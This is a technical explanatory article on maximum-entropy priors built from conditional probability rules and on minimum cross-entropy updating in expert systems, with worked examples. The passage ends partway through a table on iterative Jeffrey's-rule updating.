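# Maximum-entropy priors from conditional probability rules and minimum cross-entropy updating on case data

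## The problem: rules that leave most probabilities unstated

Maximum-entropy priors and minimum cross-entropy updating form a two-stage method for reasoning with probabilities when people have stated only a few of them. The usual setting is an expert system, a computer program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to particular cases. A physician might supply the rule "given these symptoms, the chance of the disease is 40%". A few dozen such rules are easy to write down, but they do not determine how likely the disease is in a patient without the symptoms, or in one who also has another complaint that no rule covers.

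The first stage fills the gaps by choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the rules. The second stage revises that distribution to fit the facts of a single case, changing it as little as possible. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 1985) sets out the two stages as a standard for judging the methods that expert systems of the time relied on, which needed less computation.

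### Atoms and the joint distribution

Two propositions about a patient, A ("has the symptoms") and C ("has the disease"), can be true or false in four combinations: A & C, A & ¬C, ¬A & C and ¬A & ¬C, where ¬ means "not". These combinations are called atoms. A joint distribution assigns each atom a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Every other probability can be calculated from them. P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which C is true. P(C|A), the probability of C given A, is P(A & C) divided by P(A).

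Specifying the probabilities of four atoms takes three numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. In general, n propositions give 2^n atoms and need 2^n − 1 numbers, or 1,023 for ten propositions and more than a million for twenty. Wise and Henrion's example, on diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor, had 18 propositions and 11 rules, but its joint distribution needed 262,143 numbers.

A rule P(C|A) = p has a condition A, a conclusion C and a strength p. It amounts to one equation on the atoms. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A & C) must equal p times P(A), and P(A) is itself the sum of two atoms, so the rule rearranges to

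(1 − p) × P(A & C) − p × P(A & ¬C) = 0.

With p = 0.4, the probabilities of the two atoms in which A is true must be in the ratio 2 to 3. The equation is linear, meaning it only adds multiples of atom probabilities and never multiplies the probabilities together. It does not constrain how common the symptoms are, or how the remaining probability divides between the two atoms in which A is false. A rule with a longer condition constrains even less of the distribution. With three propositions, P(C|A & B) = p relates two of the eight atoms.

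All three distributions below satisfy P(C|A) = 0.4.

| Distribution | A & C | A & ¬C | ¬A & C | ¬A & ¬C | P(A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Disease rare | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Disease common | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Because the equations are linear, any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy the rules also satisfies them. So if two distributions fit, infinitely many do. Each rule removes at most one degree of freedom, so the 11 rules of the reactor example left at least 262,132 undetermined.

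Experts state rules rather than the probability of every atom partly because there are so many atoms. Goldman (1987), in *Efficient Methods for Calculating Maximum Entropy Distributions*, observes that experts also often find it easier to express what they know as conditional probabilities. She warns, however, that subjective estimates are a well-known source of contradictory constraints. If an expert's rules contradict one another, no distribution satisfies them all. The method in its basic form assumes that at least one distribution satisfies the rules.

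### How far one rule leaves the answer open

The probability of the conclusion splits into two parts:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|¬A) × (1 − P(A)).

The rule gives P(C|A) = 0.4. Suppose the expert adds that 30% of patients have the symptoms. Those patients contribute 0.12 to P(C), but P(C|¬A) can still take any value from 0 to 1, so P(C) can lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.82. The width of that range is 1 − P(A), whatever the strength of the rule. If only 5% of patients have the symptom, P(C) can lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.97. If the expert has no figure for P(A), every value of P(C) strictly between 0 and 1 is possible.

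Wise and Henrion gave formulas for three points in the range. Setting P(C|¬A) to 0 gives the lowest value, which they labelled maximum correlation, and setting it to 1 gives the highest, which they labelled minimum correlation. Their "independence" formula sets P(C|¬A) to 0.5, which gives 0.47 here. The "independence" label is loose, because if C were really independent of A, the disease would be as likely without the symptoms as with them, and P(C|¬A) would be 0.4. Wise and Henrion granted that such assumptions were somewhat arbitrary.

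The choice of formula also determines whether P(C) rises or falls when P(A) changes. Suppose P(A) rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the conditional probabilities stay fixed. P(C) rises from 0.12 to 0.32 under the maximum-correlation formula, but falls from 0.82 to 0.52 under the minimum-correlation formula and from 0.47 to 0.42 under the "independence" formula. The rule alone therefore does not determine whether stronger evidence of the symptoms should make the disease more or less likely.

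A second rule may not help. Let B be another symptom, with P(C|B) = 0.7, and consider a patient who has both A and B. If each symptom occurs in 30% of patients and the two occur together in 5%, both rules can hold whether everyone in that 5% has the disease or nobody does, so P(C|A & B) can be anything from 0 to 1. A physician would consult the program about just this sort of patient, and any program that returns a single number has made some assumption about how the symptoms combine.

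### Conditioning, entropy and cross-entropy

Conditioning is the usual way to revise a distribution after learning that an event is certainly true. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, describe it as generally agreed upon for that purpose. It sets the probability of every atom that conflicts with the event to zero and divides the others by the event's old probability, so that they again sum to 1. If we start from the balanced distribution in the table and learn that the patient has the symptoms, the four atoms go from 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.40, 0.60, 0 and 0, and the probability of disease falls from 0.45 to 0.40. If we learn instead that the patient has the disease, the probability of the symptoms becomes 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44.

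The facts of a case are often less certain than this. A hurried examination might leave the physician only 80% sure of the symptoms, and therefore unable to condition on either A or ¬A. Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, held that there is no formally correct Bayesian way to handle such information directly. That claim is contestable, since Grove and Halpern defend conditioning in one case where others had abandoned it, but it explains why the method needs a second measure besides entropy.

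Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The starting point is the information in a single piece of news, which is −log P(x) when x is the proposition that turns out true: the less probable x was, the more one learns. The logarithm is there because the information in two independent propositions should add up, a requirement that, as Shore (1985), in *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference, and AI*, explains, essentially forces this formula apart from the base of the logarithm. Entropy is the average of that information over all the atoms:

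H(q) = −Σ q log q.

Here q is the joint distribution, the sum runs over its atoms, logarithms are natural, and an atom of probability zero contributes nothing. With four atoms, the uniform distribution, which gives each atom probability 0.25, has the greatest possible entropy, log 4, or 1.386. The balanced distribution has entropy 1.376. If one atom is certain, the entropy is 0. The "disease rare" and "disease common" distributions both have entropy 0.392, although they imply opposite conclusions about the disease, because entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which atom has which probability.

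Cross-entropy compares two distributions, an old one p and a candidate replacement q:

Σ q log(q/p).

The cross-entropy of q relative to p is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose p is the balanced distribution and the new fact is that P(A) is now 0.8. One candidate for q keeps the 2-to-3 ratio between the A atoms, assigns 0.32, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.10, and has a cross-entropy of 0.193. Another reverses the ratio, assigns 0.48, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.10, and has a cross-entropy of 0.258. Both agree with the new fact, but the second has a higher cross-entropy because it also changes the chance of disease given the symptoms, about which the physician has learned nothing.

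Cross-entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is 0.193 from the balanced distribution to the first candidate, but 0.223 with p and q exchanged. It is infinite whenever q gives some probability to an atom that had none under p, so an update that minimises it can never give positive probability to a combination that the old distribution ruled out.

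If p is uniform over N atoms, the cross-entropy of q relative to p equals log N − H(q), so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the entropy H(q). Shore therefore treats maximum entropy as the special case of minimum relative entropy that starts from a uniform distribution, and Voorbraak (1999) notes the same link for distributions over atoms in *Probabilistic Belief Change*.

"Relative entropy" in that last sentence is another name for cross-entropy. Shore also lists discrimination information, directed divergence, I-divergence and K-L number, and the common modern name is Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some writers use "relative entropy" for the negative of the quantity above, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics does in its entry *Kullback Leibler information*. Hunter (1986), in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, calls the updating method maximum relative entropy inference,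 which fits only with the sign reversed.

Machine learning can cause a more serious confusion for present-day readers, because "cross-entropy" there usually means −Σ q log p, the quantity defined above plus H(q). The extra term matters when p is fixed and q is the unknown. In the example with P(A) = 0.8, minimising the machine-learning version would put the whole 0.8 on A & ¬C, because that was the more probable of the two A atoms beforehand. A patient with the symptoms would then have zero probability of having the disease.

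### Where the procedure came from

Both measures were in use well before anyone applied them to expert systems. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the distribution of greatest entropy consistent with that knowledge. He used the idea to rebuild statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, as a form of inference. According to Shore, the statistician Solomon Kullback introduced minimising relative entropy as a general method of statistical inference, in a book first published in 1959.

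Two early expert systems, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, instead combined separate pieces of evidence by fixed formulas. In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far evidence supports or undermines a conclusion. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 1992) states that certainty factors became the standard way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems. PROSPECTOR, which Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) describe in *PROSPECTOR* as a consultation program for mineral exploration, represented models of ore deposits as networks of inference rules, and the expert had to supply both P(C|A) and P(C|¬A). Fixed formulas were attractive because they were fast, needed little data and were easy to explain.

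Researchers began applying entropy methods to expert systems in the early 1980s. John Lemmer and Stephen Barth proposed minimum-information updating for these systems in 1982, and Cheeseman published *A Method of Computing Generalized Bayesian Probability Values for Expert Systems* in 1983. Goldman credits Cheeseman with a clever rearrangement of the long sums over atoms in a maximum-entropy calculation.

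Wise and Henrion instead wanted to test a belief held by many researchers, that a program's conclusions hardly depended on how it handled uncertainty. They had found no experimental test of it. Their test required a reference answer computed from the same rules and the same case as the program under test. They accepted that this computation would be slow and feasible only for small problems, since they needed the answer only for comparison.

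Their notation separates the two kinds of input. R stands for the rules, which describe the domain in general, and D for the case data, the certain or uncertain facts about the one case at hand. The maximum-entropy prior is p₀ and the revised distribution is p₁. With q ranging over joint distributions on the atoms, the whole procedure is:

p₀ = the q that maximises −Σ q log q, subject to R

p₁ = the q that minimises Σ q log(q/p₀), subject to D

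## Stage one: choosing the prior from the rules

p₀ is the joint distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the rules. If the rules are consistent, there is exactly one such distribution. Peñaloza and Potyka (2016) derive this in *Probabilistic Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCP* from two facts. First, the distributions that satisfy the rules form a closed, convex set, one that contains its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. Second, entropy is strictly concave, meaning that an equal mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their two entropies. If two distributions tied for the greatest entropy, their mixture would also satisfy the rules and would have more entropy than either.

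### One factor for each rule

The usual way to maximise a quantity subject to equations is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It multiplies each equation by an unknown number, the multiplier, adds the results to the quantity, and sets the derivatives of the total to zero.

Take rule j, with strength p_j. An atom fulfils the rule if the condition and the conclusion are both true in it, violates the rule if the condition is true and the conclusion false, and lies outside the rule if the condition is false. Let the atom's score f_j be 1 − p_j if it fulfils the rule, −p_j if it violates the rule, and 0 if it lies outside. The linear equation for the rule then takes the short form Σ f_j q = 0, with the sum running over all atoms. With a multiplier β_j for each rule, and another, μ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, the expression to maximise is

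−Σ q log q + μ(Σ q − 1) + Σ_j β_j Σ f_j q.

Setting its derivative with respect to the probability of one atom to zero gives

−log q − 1 + μ + Σ_j β_j f_j = 0,

and therefore

q = (1/Z) × exp(Σ_j β_j f_j),

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Shore gives the same exponential form for any set of constraints that fix average values.

Since the exponential of a sum is a product, every atom's probability is a product of one factor per rule. The factor is exp(β_j(1 − p_j)) if the atom fulfils the rule, exp(−β_j p_j) if it violates the rule, and 1 if it lies outside the rule's condition. Two atoms that stand in the same relation to every rule therefore have the same probability. The formula needs only one multiplier per rule, so in Wise and Henrion's reactor example, 11 multipliers would determine all 262,143 numbers of the joint distribution.

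The multipliers themselves are harder to find. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) states the same result for constraints that fix the probabilities of propositions, with one weight per constraint, and adds that the stated probabilities do not in general describe the distribution directly. This is because a rule's multiplier depends on the other rules as well as on its own strength, so one must solve for all the multipliers together, usually by computer. With only one rule, the algebra is short enough to do by hand.

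### A single rule

For the rule P(C|A) = p, the atom A & C has the weight exp(β(1 − p)), the atom A & ¬C has the weight exp(−βp), and the two atoms in which A is false have the weight 1 each. The rule requires P(A & C) to be p/(1 − p) times P(A & ¬C), so e^β must equal p/(1 − p). Substituting this into the weights gives

| Atom | Weight |
|---|---|
| A & C | p × e^H(p) |
| A & ¬C | (1 − p) × e^H(p) |
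| ¬A & C | 1 |
| ¬A & ¬C | 1 |

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, and e^H(p) is e raised to that power. The weights add up to e^H(p) + 2, so

P(A) = e^H(p) / (e^H(p) + 2).

The formula effectively counts possibilities. When A is true, the choice between C and ¬C is as uncertain as a choice among e^H(p) equally likely outcomes. At p = 0.5 that number is 2, the same as the number of atoms in which A is false, so P(A) is 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is 1.384, and P(A) is about 0.41. At p = 1 there is no uncertainty about C once A is true, so A counts as one possibility against two and P(A) is 1/3. P(A) depends only on how far p is from 0.5, so p = 0.1 also gives about 0.41.

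For the physician's rule with p = 0.4, the four atoms get 0.198, 0.297, 0.253 and 0.253. The "balanced" distribution, with 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, was thus nearly right, and its entropy matches the maximum to three decimals. With p = 0.9, the atoms get 0.3681, 0.0409, 0.2955 and 0.2955, which makes P(C) about 0.66. As the rule gets stronger, P(C) rises to 0.671 near p = 0.97, then falls to 0.667 at p = 1, because by then the fall in P(A) outweighs the rise in P(C|A).

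Stage one produces a figure for how common the symptoms are, even though the expert supplied none. Philosophers debate whether P(A) should fall as the rule gets stronger, a question known as the Judy Benjamin problem. The effect also occurs in richer rule sets. Peñaloza and Potyka give a medical example in which 5% of patients have an antibiotic-resistant infection, and 80% of heavy antibiotic users have one. These two statements allow any share of heavy users up to 6.25%. The maximum-entropy prior sets it at 4.75%, without any data on how many heavy users there are.

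An expert who knows how common the condition is can add P(A) as a further constraint, which is a rule whose condition is always true. This leaves open only how to divide the remaining probability between the two atoms in which A is false, and maximum entropy divides it equally. With P(A) = 0.3 and P(C|A) = 0.4, the answer is P(C) = 0.12 + 0.35 = 0.47. Wise and Henrion's "independence" formula gave the same figure, because its somewhat arbitrary choice of 0.5 for P(C|¬A) coincides with maximum entropy for a single rule with a known P(A).

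### A rule with two conditions

Wise and Henrion regarded a conclusion that depends on several conditions at once as probably the most typical form of rule in an expert system. The simplest case is P(C|A & B) = p. Of the eight atoms, one fulfils the rule, one violates it and six lie outside, so by the same algebra

P(A & B) = e^H(p) / (e^H(p) + 6).

P(A) also includes the two atoms in which A is true and B is false, so it equals (e^H(p) + 2) / (e^H(p) + 6), and P(B) is the same by symmetry. The table compares the two kinds of rule.

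| Strength p | e^H(p) | One condition: P(A) | Two conditions: P(A & B) | Two conditions: P(A) × P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 1.842 | 0.479 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 1.384 | 0.409 | 0.187 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.184 |

The last two columns agree only at p = 0.5, so A and B are independent only at that strength. At every other strength, P(A & B) is less than P(A) × P(B) by (4 − 2e^H(p)) / (e^H(p) + 6)². At p = 1, the two values are 1/7 and 9/49. The rule makes A and B together less probable, for the same reason that a one-condition rule makes A less probable, but it does not lower the probability of the atoms with only one of them. A patient who has one symptom is therefore less likely to have the other.

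*Coherent Knowledge Processing at Maximum Entropy by SPIRIT* (Rödder and Meyer, 1996) gives the case p = 0.9 as an example. SPIRIT is a program for building expert systems that stores the information it is given as a maximum-entropy distribution. The six outside atoms each have probability 0.1354, the fulfilling atom 0.1687 and the violating atom 0.0187. P(B|A) is 0.409, whereas P(B|¬A) is exactly 0.5.

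SPIRIT also offers an option, which Rödder and Meyer call "ground", that keeps the probability of the condition at its value before the rule was added. With the 0.9 rule, each outside atom then stays at 0.125, the fulfilling atom gets 0.225 and the violating atom 0.025, and A and B remain independent. Rödder and Meyer prefer the ordinary treatment, which they call "float", because the "ground" distribution has lower entropy (1.987 against 1.999 in natural logarithms) and so contains information that is not in the rule. They included "ground" mainly for importing Bayesian networks, models in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Their argument is sound if the rule is all the expert knows, but weaker if the expert thinks of A and B as separate causes of C and has left out their independence as too obvious to mention.

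### Which independences the prior contains

Although a shared rule can create an unwanted dependence, the prior also contains many independences that no one has written down. Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, finds them with a graph that has a point for each variable and a line between two points if some rule mentions both variables. If every path from X to Y passes through a set of variables Z, then X and Y are independent given Z in the maximum-entropy prior. If no path connects X and Y, they are independent outright.

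The theorem follows from the product form, in which each factor depends only on the variables in its own rule. Once the values of Z are fixed, no remaining factor contains variables from both sides, so the product splits into a part for the side of X and a part for the side of Y. The two sides are therefore independent given Z. Variables that are not separated may still be independent, but the theorem can't be used to show it. For the rule P(C|A & B) = p, for example, the points for A, B and C form a triangle, so no third variable separates A from B and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

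The theorem settles the case of the patient with two symptoms, for whom the rules P(C|A) = 0.4 and P(C|B) = 0.7 allowed any chance of disease from 0 to 1. The graph has one line from A to C and another from C to B, so A and B are independent given C. In terms of odds, where the odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, Bayes' theorem then gives

odds(C|A & B) = odds(C|A) × odds(C|B) / odds(C).

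The rules give odds of 2/3 and 7/3 on the right-hand side. Solving numerically for the two multipliers gives P(A) = 0.47, P(B) = 0.45 and P(C) = 0.53, so the odds of C are 1.11 and P(C|A & B) is about 0.58. This at least looks like a reasonable compromise between 0.4 and 0.7.

It depends, however, on 53% of patients having the disease. If the physician adds that only 5% have it, the formula still holds, because the new constraint involves only C and so adds no line to the graph. But the odds of C are now 1/19, and P(C|A & B) rises to 0.97. Relative to this low base rate, each symptom is strong evidence for the disease, and the two together are nearly conclusive. A physician who left out the base rate would get 0.58 and no warning that anything was missing.

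In an example from Lukasiewicz, a whole rule is missing. A burglary (A) would probably set off an alarm (B), and the alarm would probably prompt the owner's daughter to phone him (C), but the owner can give a probability only for the last step, P(C|B) = u. Because no rule mentions the burglary, it is independent of everything else in the prior. The probability of the alarm given a burglary is therefore just P(B), which the one-rule formula puts at 0.5 for u = 0.5 and 0.41 for u = 0.9. The estimate of how well the alarm detects burglars thus depends on how likely the daughter is to phone when it goes off, which Lukasiewicz finds highly counter-intuitive. This happens partly because of the one-rule formula and partly because the method treats two propositions as independent when the expert gives no rule connecting them.

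When the rules state all the links, the automatic independences save a good deal of work. Lukasiewicz proves that if each variable in a Bayesian network has at most one parent (a variable with an arrow leading to it), then maximum entropy applied to the network's conditional probabilities recovers exactly the network's joint distribution, without using the arrows as input. The result fails with several parents, because the parents become dependent, as A and B did above. Rödder and Meyer re-entered a well-known network for diagnosing "blue babies", infants born with a heart defect, and needed 164 facts and rules where the original had 341 probabilities. The resulting diagnoses were very similar, though Rödder and Meyer call their tests unprofessional and admit to minimal medical knowledge.

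Landes and Williamson (2022), in *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Consistent Datasets*, use the same property to combine datasets that measure different but overlapping sets of variables. They learn a graph from each dataset, overlay the graphs, and identify which independences the maximum-entropy distribution must have. They see this as a principled alternative to assuming independences ad hoc. That is fair to the extent that the independences follow from a single principle applied everywhere, but they are still assumptions about the world and may be false.

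### Rules without exceptions and rules that conflict

A strength of exactly 1 or 0 needs separate treatment because the multiplier β = log(p/(1 − p)) becomes infinite. The weights in the one-rule table remain finite, however. As p approaches 1, the violating atom's weight goes to 0 and the fulfilling atom's weight goes to 1. In practice, one deletes the atoms that the rule forbids and maximises entropy over the rest.

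Peñaloza and Potyka note that an atom has probability zero in the maximum-entropy distribution only if the constraints force it to. Stage two cannot raise a probability of zero, so any atom ruled out in stage one stays ruled out. If an expert enters 1 to mean "nearly always", the exceptions become impossible for every future patient, whereas entering 0.999 would keep them possible.

Rules can also conflict, and the conflict is not always obvious. For example, any two of the rules P(C|A) = 0.9, P(A) = 0.5 and P(C) = 0.3 can hold together, but not all three, because the first two imply P(A & C) = 0.45, which is more than P(C). *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) uses the name Rule-PSAT ("rule probabilistic satisfiability") for the problem of deciding whether any distribution satisfies a given set of rules.

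Rules that directly contradict each other can go undetected when nobody has stated how common their condition is. Suppose two experts contribute P(C|A) = 0.9 and P(C|A) = 0.8. As linear equations, these require P(A & C) to be both nine times and four times P(A & ¬C), which is possible only if both are zero. The program therefore reports no conflict and gives the symptoms probability zero. Lukasiewicz's definitions, like those of many writers, count a rule as satisfied when its condition has probability zero. Peñaloza and Potyka remark that some authors require the condition to have positive probability instead, but that strict inequalities are hard to compute with and the difference is negligible in many cases. The difference matters here because requiring P(A) > 0 would make the two rules inconsistent.

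The example also shows a limit of a continuity theorem. Peñaloza and Potyka prove that their conclusions change continuously as the constraints change, so rounding errors in the arithmetic do no great damage. Following the logician Jeff Paris, they measure change by comparing the sets of distributions that the constraints allow, rather than the numbers that the expert entered. If both experts say 0.9, the second rule is redundant and P(A) is 0.41. If one of them says 0.89, P(A) drops to zero. The theorem doesn't rule out this jump, because the small change in the number greatly shrinks the set of allowed distributions.

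The program SPIRIT detects inconsistent rules and helps the user revise them. *MESA* (1991), which describes a method for finding maximum-entropy distributions by simulated annealing, a kind of random search, notes that experts' rules may well be inconsistent in practice. It treats each rule strength as a noisy observation of the true conditional probability, as if the expert had counted a sample of cases in which the condition held. Each joint distribution then has a likelihood, the probability of those observations if the distribution were correct, so a distribution can fit well without matching any strength exactly. When datasets disagree about a variable they share, Landes and Williamson suggest the simpler method of averaging the measured frequencies, weighted by the number of observations behind each. All three methods require some judgement of how far to trust each source, which the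 rules alone do not provide.

### How the answer depends on the list of possibilities

The calculation for a single rule counted two atoms in which A is false. That number came from describing patients by two propositions. Suppose the expert describes those without the symptoms more finely, as either healthy or ill with something else. Each alternative can occur with or without C, so four atoms now lie outside the rule, and

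P(A) = e^H(p) / (e^H(p) + 4).

For the rule with strength 0.9, splitting one category into two lowers P(A) from 0.41 to about 0.26 and P(C) from 0.66 to 0.60, even though the expert has learned nothing new about patients.

*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (Halpern and Koller, 2004) opens with two examples of the same kind. If the only proposition is "colourful" and nothing else is known, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If there are instead three propositions, red, blue and green, and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, seven of the eight atoms are colourful and the probability is 7/8. The second example uses the rule that half of all birds fly. With the propositions "bird" and "flies", the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. With the propositions "bird" and "flying bird", and the requirement that every flying bird be a bird, only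 three atoms are possible. Two of them are birds, so the probability becomes 2/3, although neither vocabulary is obviously wrong.

Wise and Henrion defended their standard partly by pointing out that its result does not change under any one-to-one transformation of the coordinates that describe events. Splitting a category is not one-to-one, so this invariance does not apply here.

Halpern and Koller asked whether another method could avoid the problem. They call a method representation independent if it gives the same answers under every change of description that preserves the logical relations between events. Colour illustrates their argument against such methods. Suppose a method gives "colourful" some probability α strictly between 0 and 1 when nothing else is known. As bare propositions, "colourful" and "red" are logically alike, so "red" must get α too, and so must "blue" and "green".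 If the three colours exclude one another and together make up "colourful", the probability of "colourful" must be both α and 3α, which is impossible.

Halpern and Koller prove that, in general, a representation-independent method that starts only from statements that are certainly true can conclude only that an event is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability lies somewhere in between. Methods that start from probabilities have slightly more freedom. A 1995 version of the work claimed otherwise, but a counterexample along lines due to Jaeger showed that the claim was wrong. Even with probabilistic information, though, no representation-independent method can treat propositions as independent by default when nothing connects them. Maximum entropy does this, by the graph theorem, and it is one of the method's most useful features. Any method with this feature, including maximum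 entropy, must therefore depend on the vocabulary.

Before any rules are applied, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform over the atoms. Halpern and Koller also prove that the method's answers stay the same under a change of description exactly when the uniform distributions in the two descriptions agree, so applying the rules adds no further dependence on the description. Splitting every atom into the same number of parts therefore leaves the answers unchanged, but splitting only some atoms can change them. In the example of the 0.9 rule, the problem arose because only the patients without symptoms were divided.

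This explains why some defenders of maximum entropy deny that it depends on language. Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, lists the belief that it does among three "widely held misunderstandings". He can be right about what happens when the vocabulary simply grows. Suppose the expert adds a proposition D, "the patient is left-handed", and no rule that mentions it. Every atom splits into two, whether or not the rule covers it, so both weights double, to 2e^H(p) for A and 4 for ¬A, and P(A) stays at 0.41. Adding rules about left-handedness that mention none of the other propositions doesn't change P(A) either. Halpern and Koller describe the first of these properties as well known for maximum entropy, and credit Paris with proving the second. Even the first is not trivial, since Paris showed that a method that takes the centre of the set of permitted distributions, which might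 seem just as natural, lacks it.

Both sides are therefore right, but about different operations. Peñaloza and Potyka, who prove similar invariance results for their own system, say that Halpern and Koller's notion is a different one, in which the language and the rules change together. For someone building an expert system, the positive results mean that irrelevant propositions are safe to add, but they don't help in deciding whether "no symptoms" should be one category or two.

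One response is to fix the vocabulary and accept the consequences. The argument is that the choice of categories already expresses what the expert thinks is worth distinguishing, much as a machine-learning method needs some built-in bias to learn from examples. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with this argument, but they also describe a case that weighs against it. Two agents have different sensors, and so describe the world in different terms, but neither has observed anything yet. Both can describe the distance to a certain tree. If vocabulary carries information, they should disagree about that distance, and each should change its mind if they swap sensors. That seems unreasonable. The defence works best when someone has chosen the categories deliberately, and poorly when they came from whatever equipment or database was available.

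Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, interprets maximum entropy in terms of a game and distinguishes several ways of applying the resulting distributions. He argues that this distinction avoids the problem of representation in many cases, but not all.

The most direct remedy is to choose a reference distribution explicitly, instead of letting the list of atoms determine it, and minimise cross-entropy relative to it, subject to the rules. Suppose the reference gives A and ¬A probability one half each, and makes C as likely as not in either case. Under the 0.9 rule, P(A) is then 0.41. If someone later divides ¬A into two alternatives, their reference probabilities must still add up to a half, so P(A) stays at 0.41. Some arbitrariness remains, since somebody must defend the initial half, but the choice is now explicit and can be debated or replaced with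 data.

When no single reference distribution is defensible, Halpern and Koller propose using a set of them that stays the same under the changes of description the expert considers reasonable. An expert might accept replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow". A well-chosen set can even preserve a form of default independence. But each distribution in the set may lead to a different probability for the disease, so the program has to report a range. The more changes of description the expert wants to allow, the larger the set must be. If it must stay the same under every change, it has to contain every distribution that gives each possibility a nonzero probability, and the range becomes essentially the one the rules alone left open.

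## Stage two: revising the prior on the facts of a case

Stage two revises the maximum-entropy prior p₀ into p₁, the distribution with the least cross-entropy relative to p₀ that fits the facts of one case. If a fact is certain, the result is ordinary conditioning. If the data give new probabilities for mutually exclusive alternatives, the result is Jeffrey's rule. If the alternatives overlap, one has to apply Jeffrey's rule repeatedly until the distribution matches all the new probabilities.

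### Certain facts and exclusive alternatives

Suppose the alternatives y are exclusive and exhaustive, so that every atom x belongs to exactly one of them. The probability of an atom is then the probability of its alternative times the probability of the atom given that alternative. Putting this product into the logarithm splits the cross-entropy in two:

Σ_x q(x) log(q(x)/p₀(x)) = Σ_y q(y) log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + Σ_y q(y) K_y.

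Here K_y is the cross-entropy of q(x|y) relative to p₀(x|y), taken over the atoms inside y. The case data fix every q(y), so the first sum is the same for all candidates. The second sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if q(x|y) equals p₀(x|y) in every alternative that still has some probability. The minimum is therefore

p₁(x) = p₀(x|y) × q(y), for each atom x in y,

which is Jeffrey's rule. In practice, one multiplies every atom in an alternative by the ratio of that alternative's new probability to its old one.

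Conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which a fact E is certain, so E and ¬E have new probabilities 1 and 0. The rule then sets the probability of every atom outside E to zero and divides the probability of every atom inside E by p₀(E). The cross-entropy of this update is −log p₀(E), which is the information gained by learning that E is true.

The split also explains why the two candidates compared earlier have different cross-entropies, 0.193 and 0.258. The first sum is 0.193 for both, and K_y adds 0.065 for the second. John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the method from axioms that include a requirement of this kind, that information about the alternatives should not change the conditional probabilities within them.

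For the physician's rule P(C|A) = 0.4, the maximum-entropy prior gives the symptoms a probability of 0.495 and the disease 0.45. If a hurried examination leaves the physician 80% sure of the symptoms, Jeffrey's rule gives

P(C) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.42.

Stronger evidence of the symptoms has made the disease slightly less likely, a result few physicians would accept. The rule does not specify how likely the disease is without the symptoms, and stage one set that probability, P(C|¬A), to 0.5, higher than the 0.4 in the rule. If the expert also states that 5% of patients have the disease, the maximum-entropy prior puts P(C|¬A) at about 0.001, and the same examination raises P(C) from 0.05 to 0.32. The problem therefore comes from what the expert left out of the prior, since stage two only reweights the conditional probabilities it receives.

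The alternatives can be a proposition and its negation, or a larger set, such as five possible infections with new probabilities for only three of them. Wise points out that such a partial list causes no difficulty, because the remaining probability can go to "none of these".

### Facts about overlapping propositions

Two symptoms can usually occur in the same patient. Jeffrey's rule can assign a new probability to either one, but applying it to the second generally changes the probability already assigned to the first.

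A numerical test in Wise's 1986 paper shows how repetition deals with this. His prior gives A₁ and A₂ a probability of 0.5 each and gives A₁ & A₂ a probability of 1/9. Independent propositions would occur together with probability 1/4, so these two tend to exclude each other. The case data then raise both P(A₁) and P(A₂) to 0.9. (Wise's text prints 0.5 for the new P(A₂), but this must be a misprint, because his result for A₁ & A₂ is 0.801 and a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.)

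To set P(A₁) to 0.9, we multiply the two atoms in which A₁ is true by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the other two by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. P(A₂) is now 0.278, so we next multiply the atoms in which A₂ is true by 0.9/0.278 = 3.24, and the others by 0.1/0.722 = 0.138. This completes one pass. The last column below gives the cross-entropy of each step relative to the step before.

| Step | A₁ & A₂ | A₁ & ¬A₂ | ¬A₁ & A₂ | ¬A₁ & ¬A₂ | P(A₁) | P(A₂) | Cross-entropy |
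|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.111 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.500 | |
| Set A₁ | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.900 | 0.278 | 0.368 |
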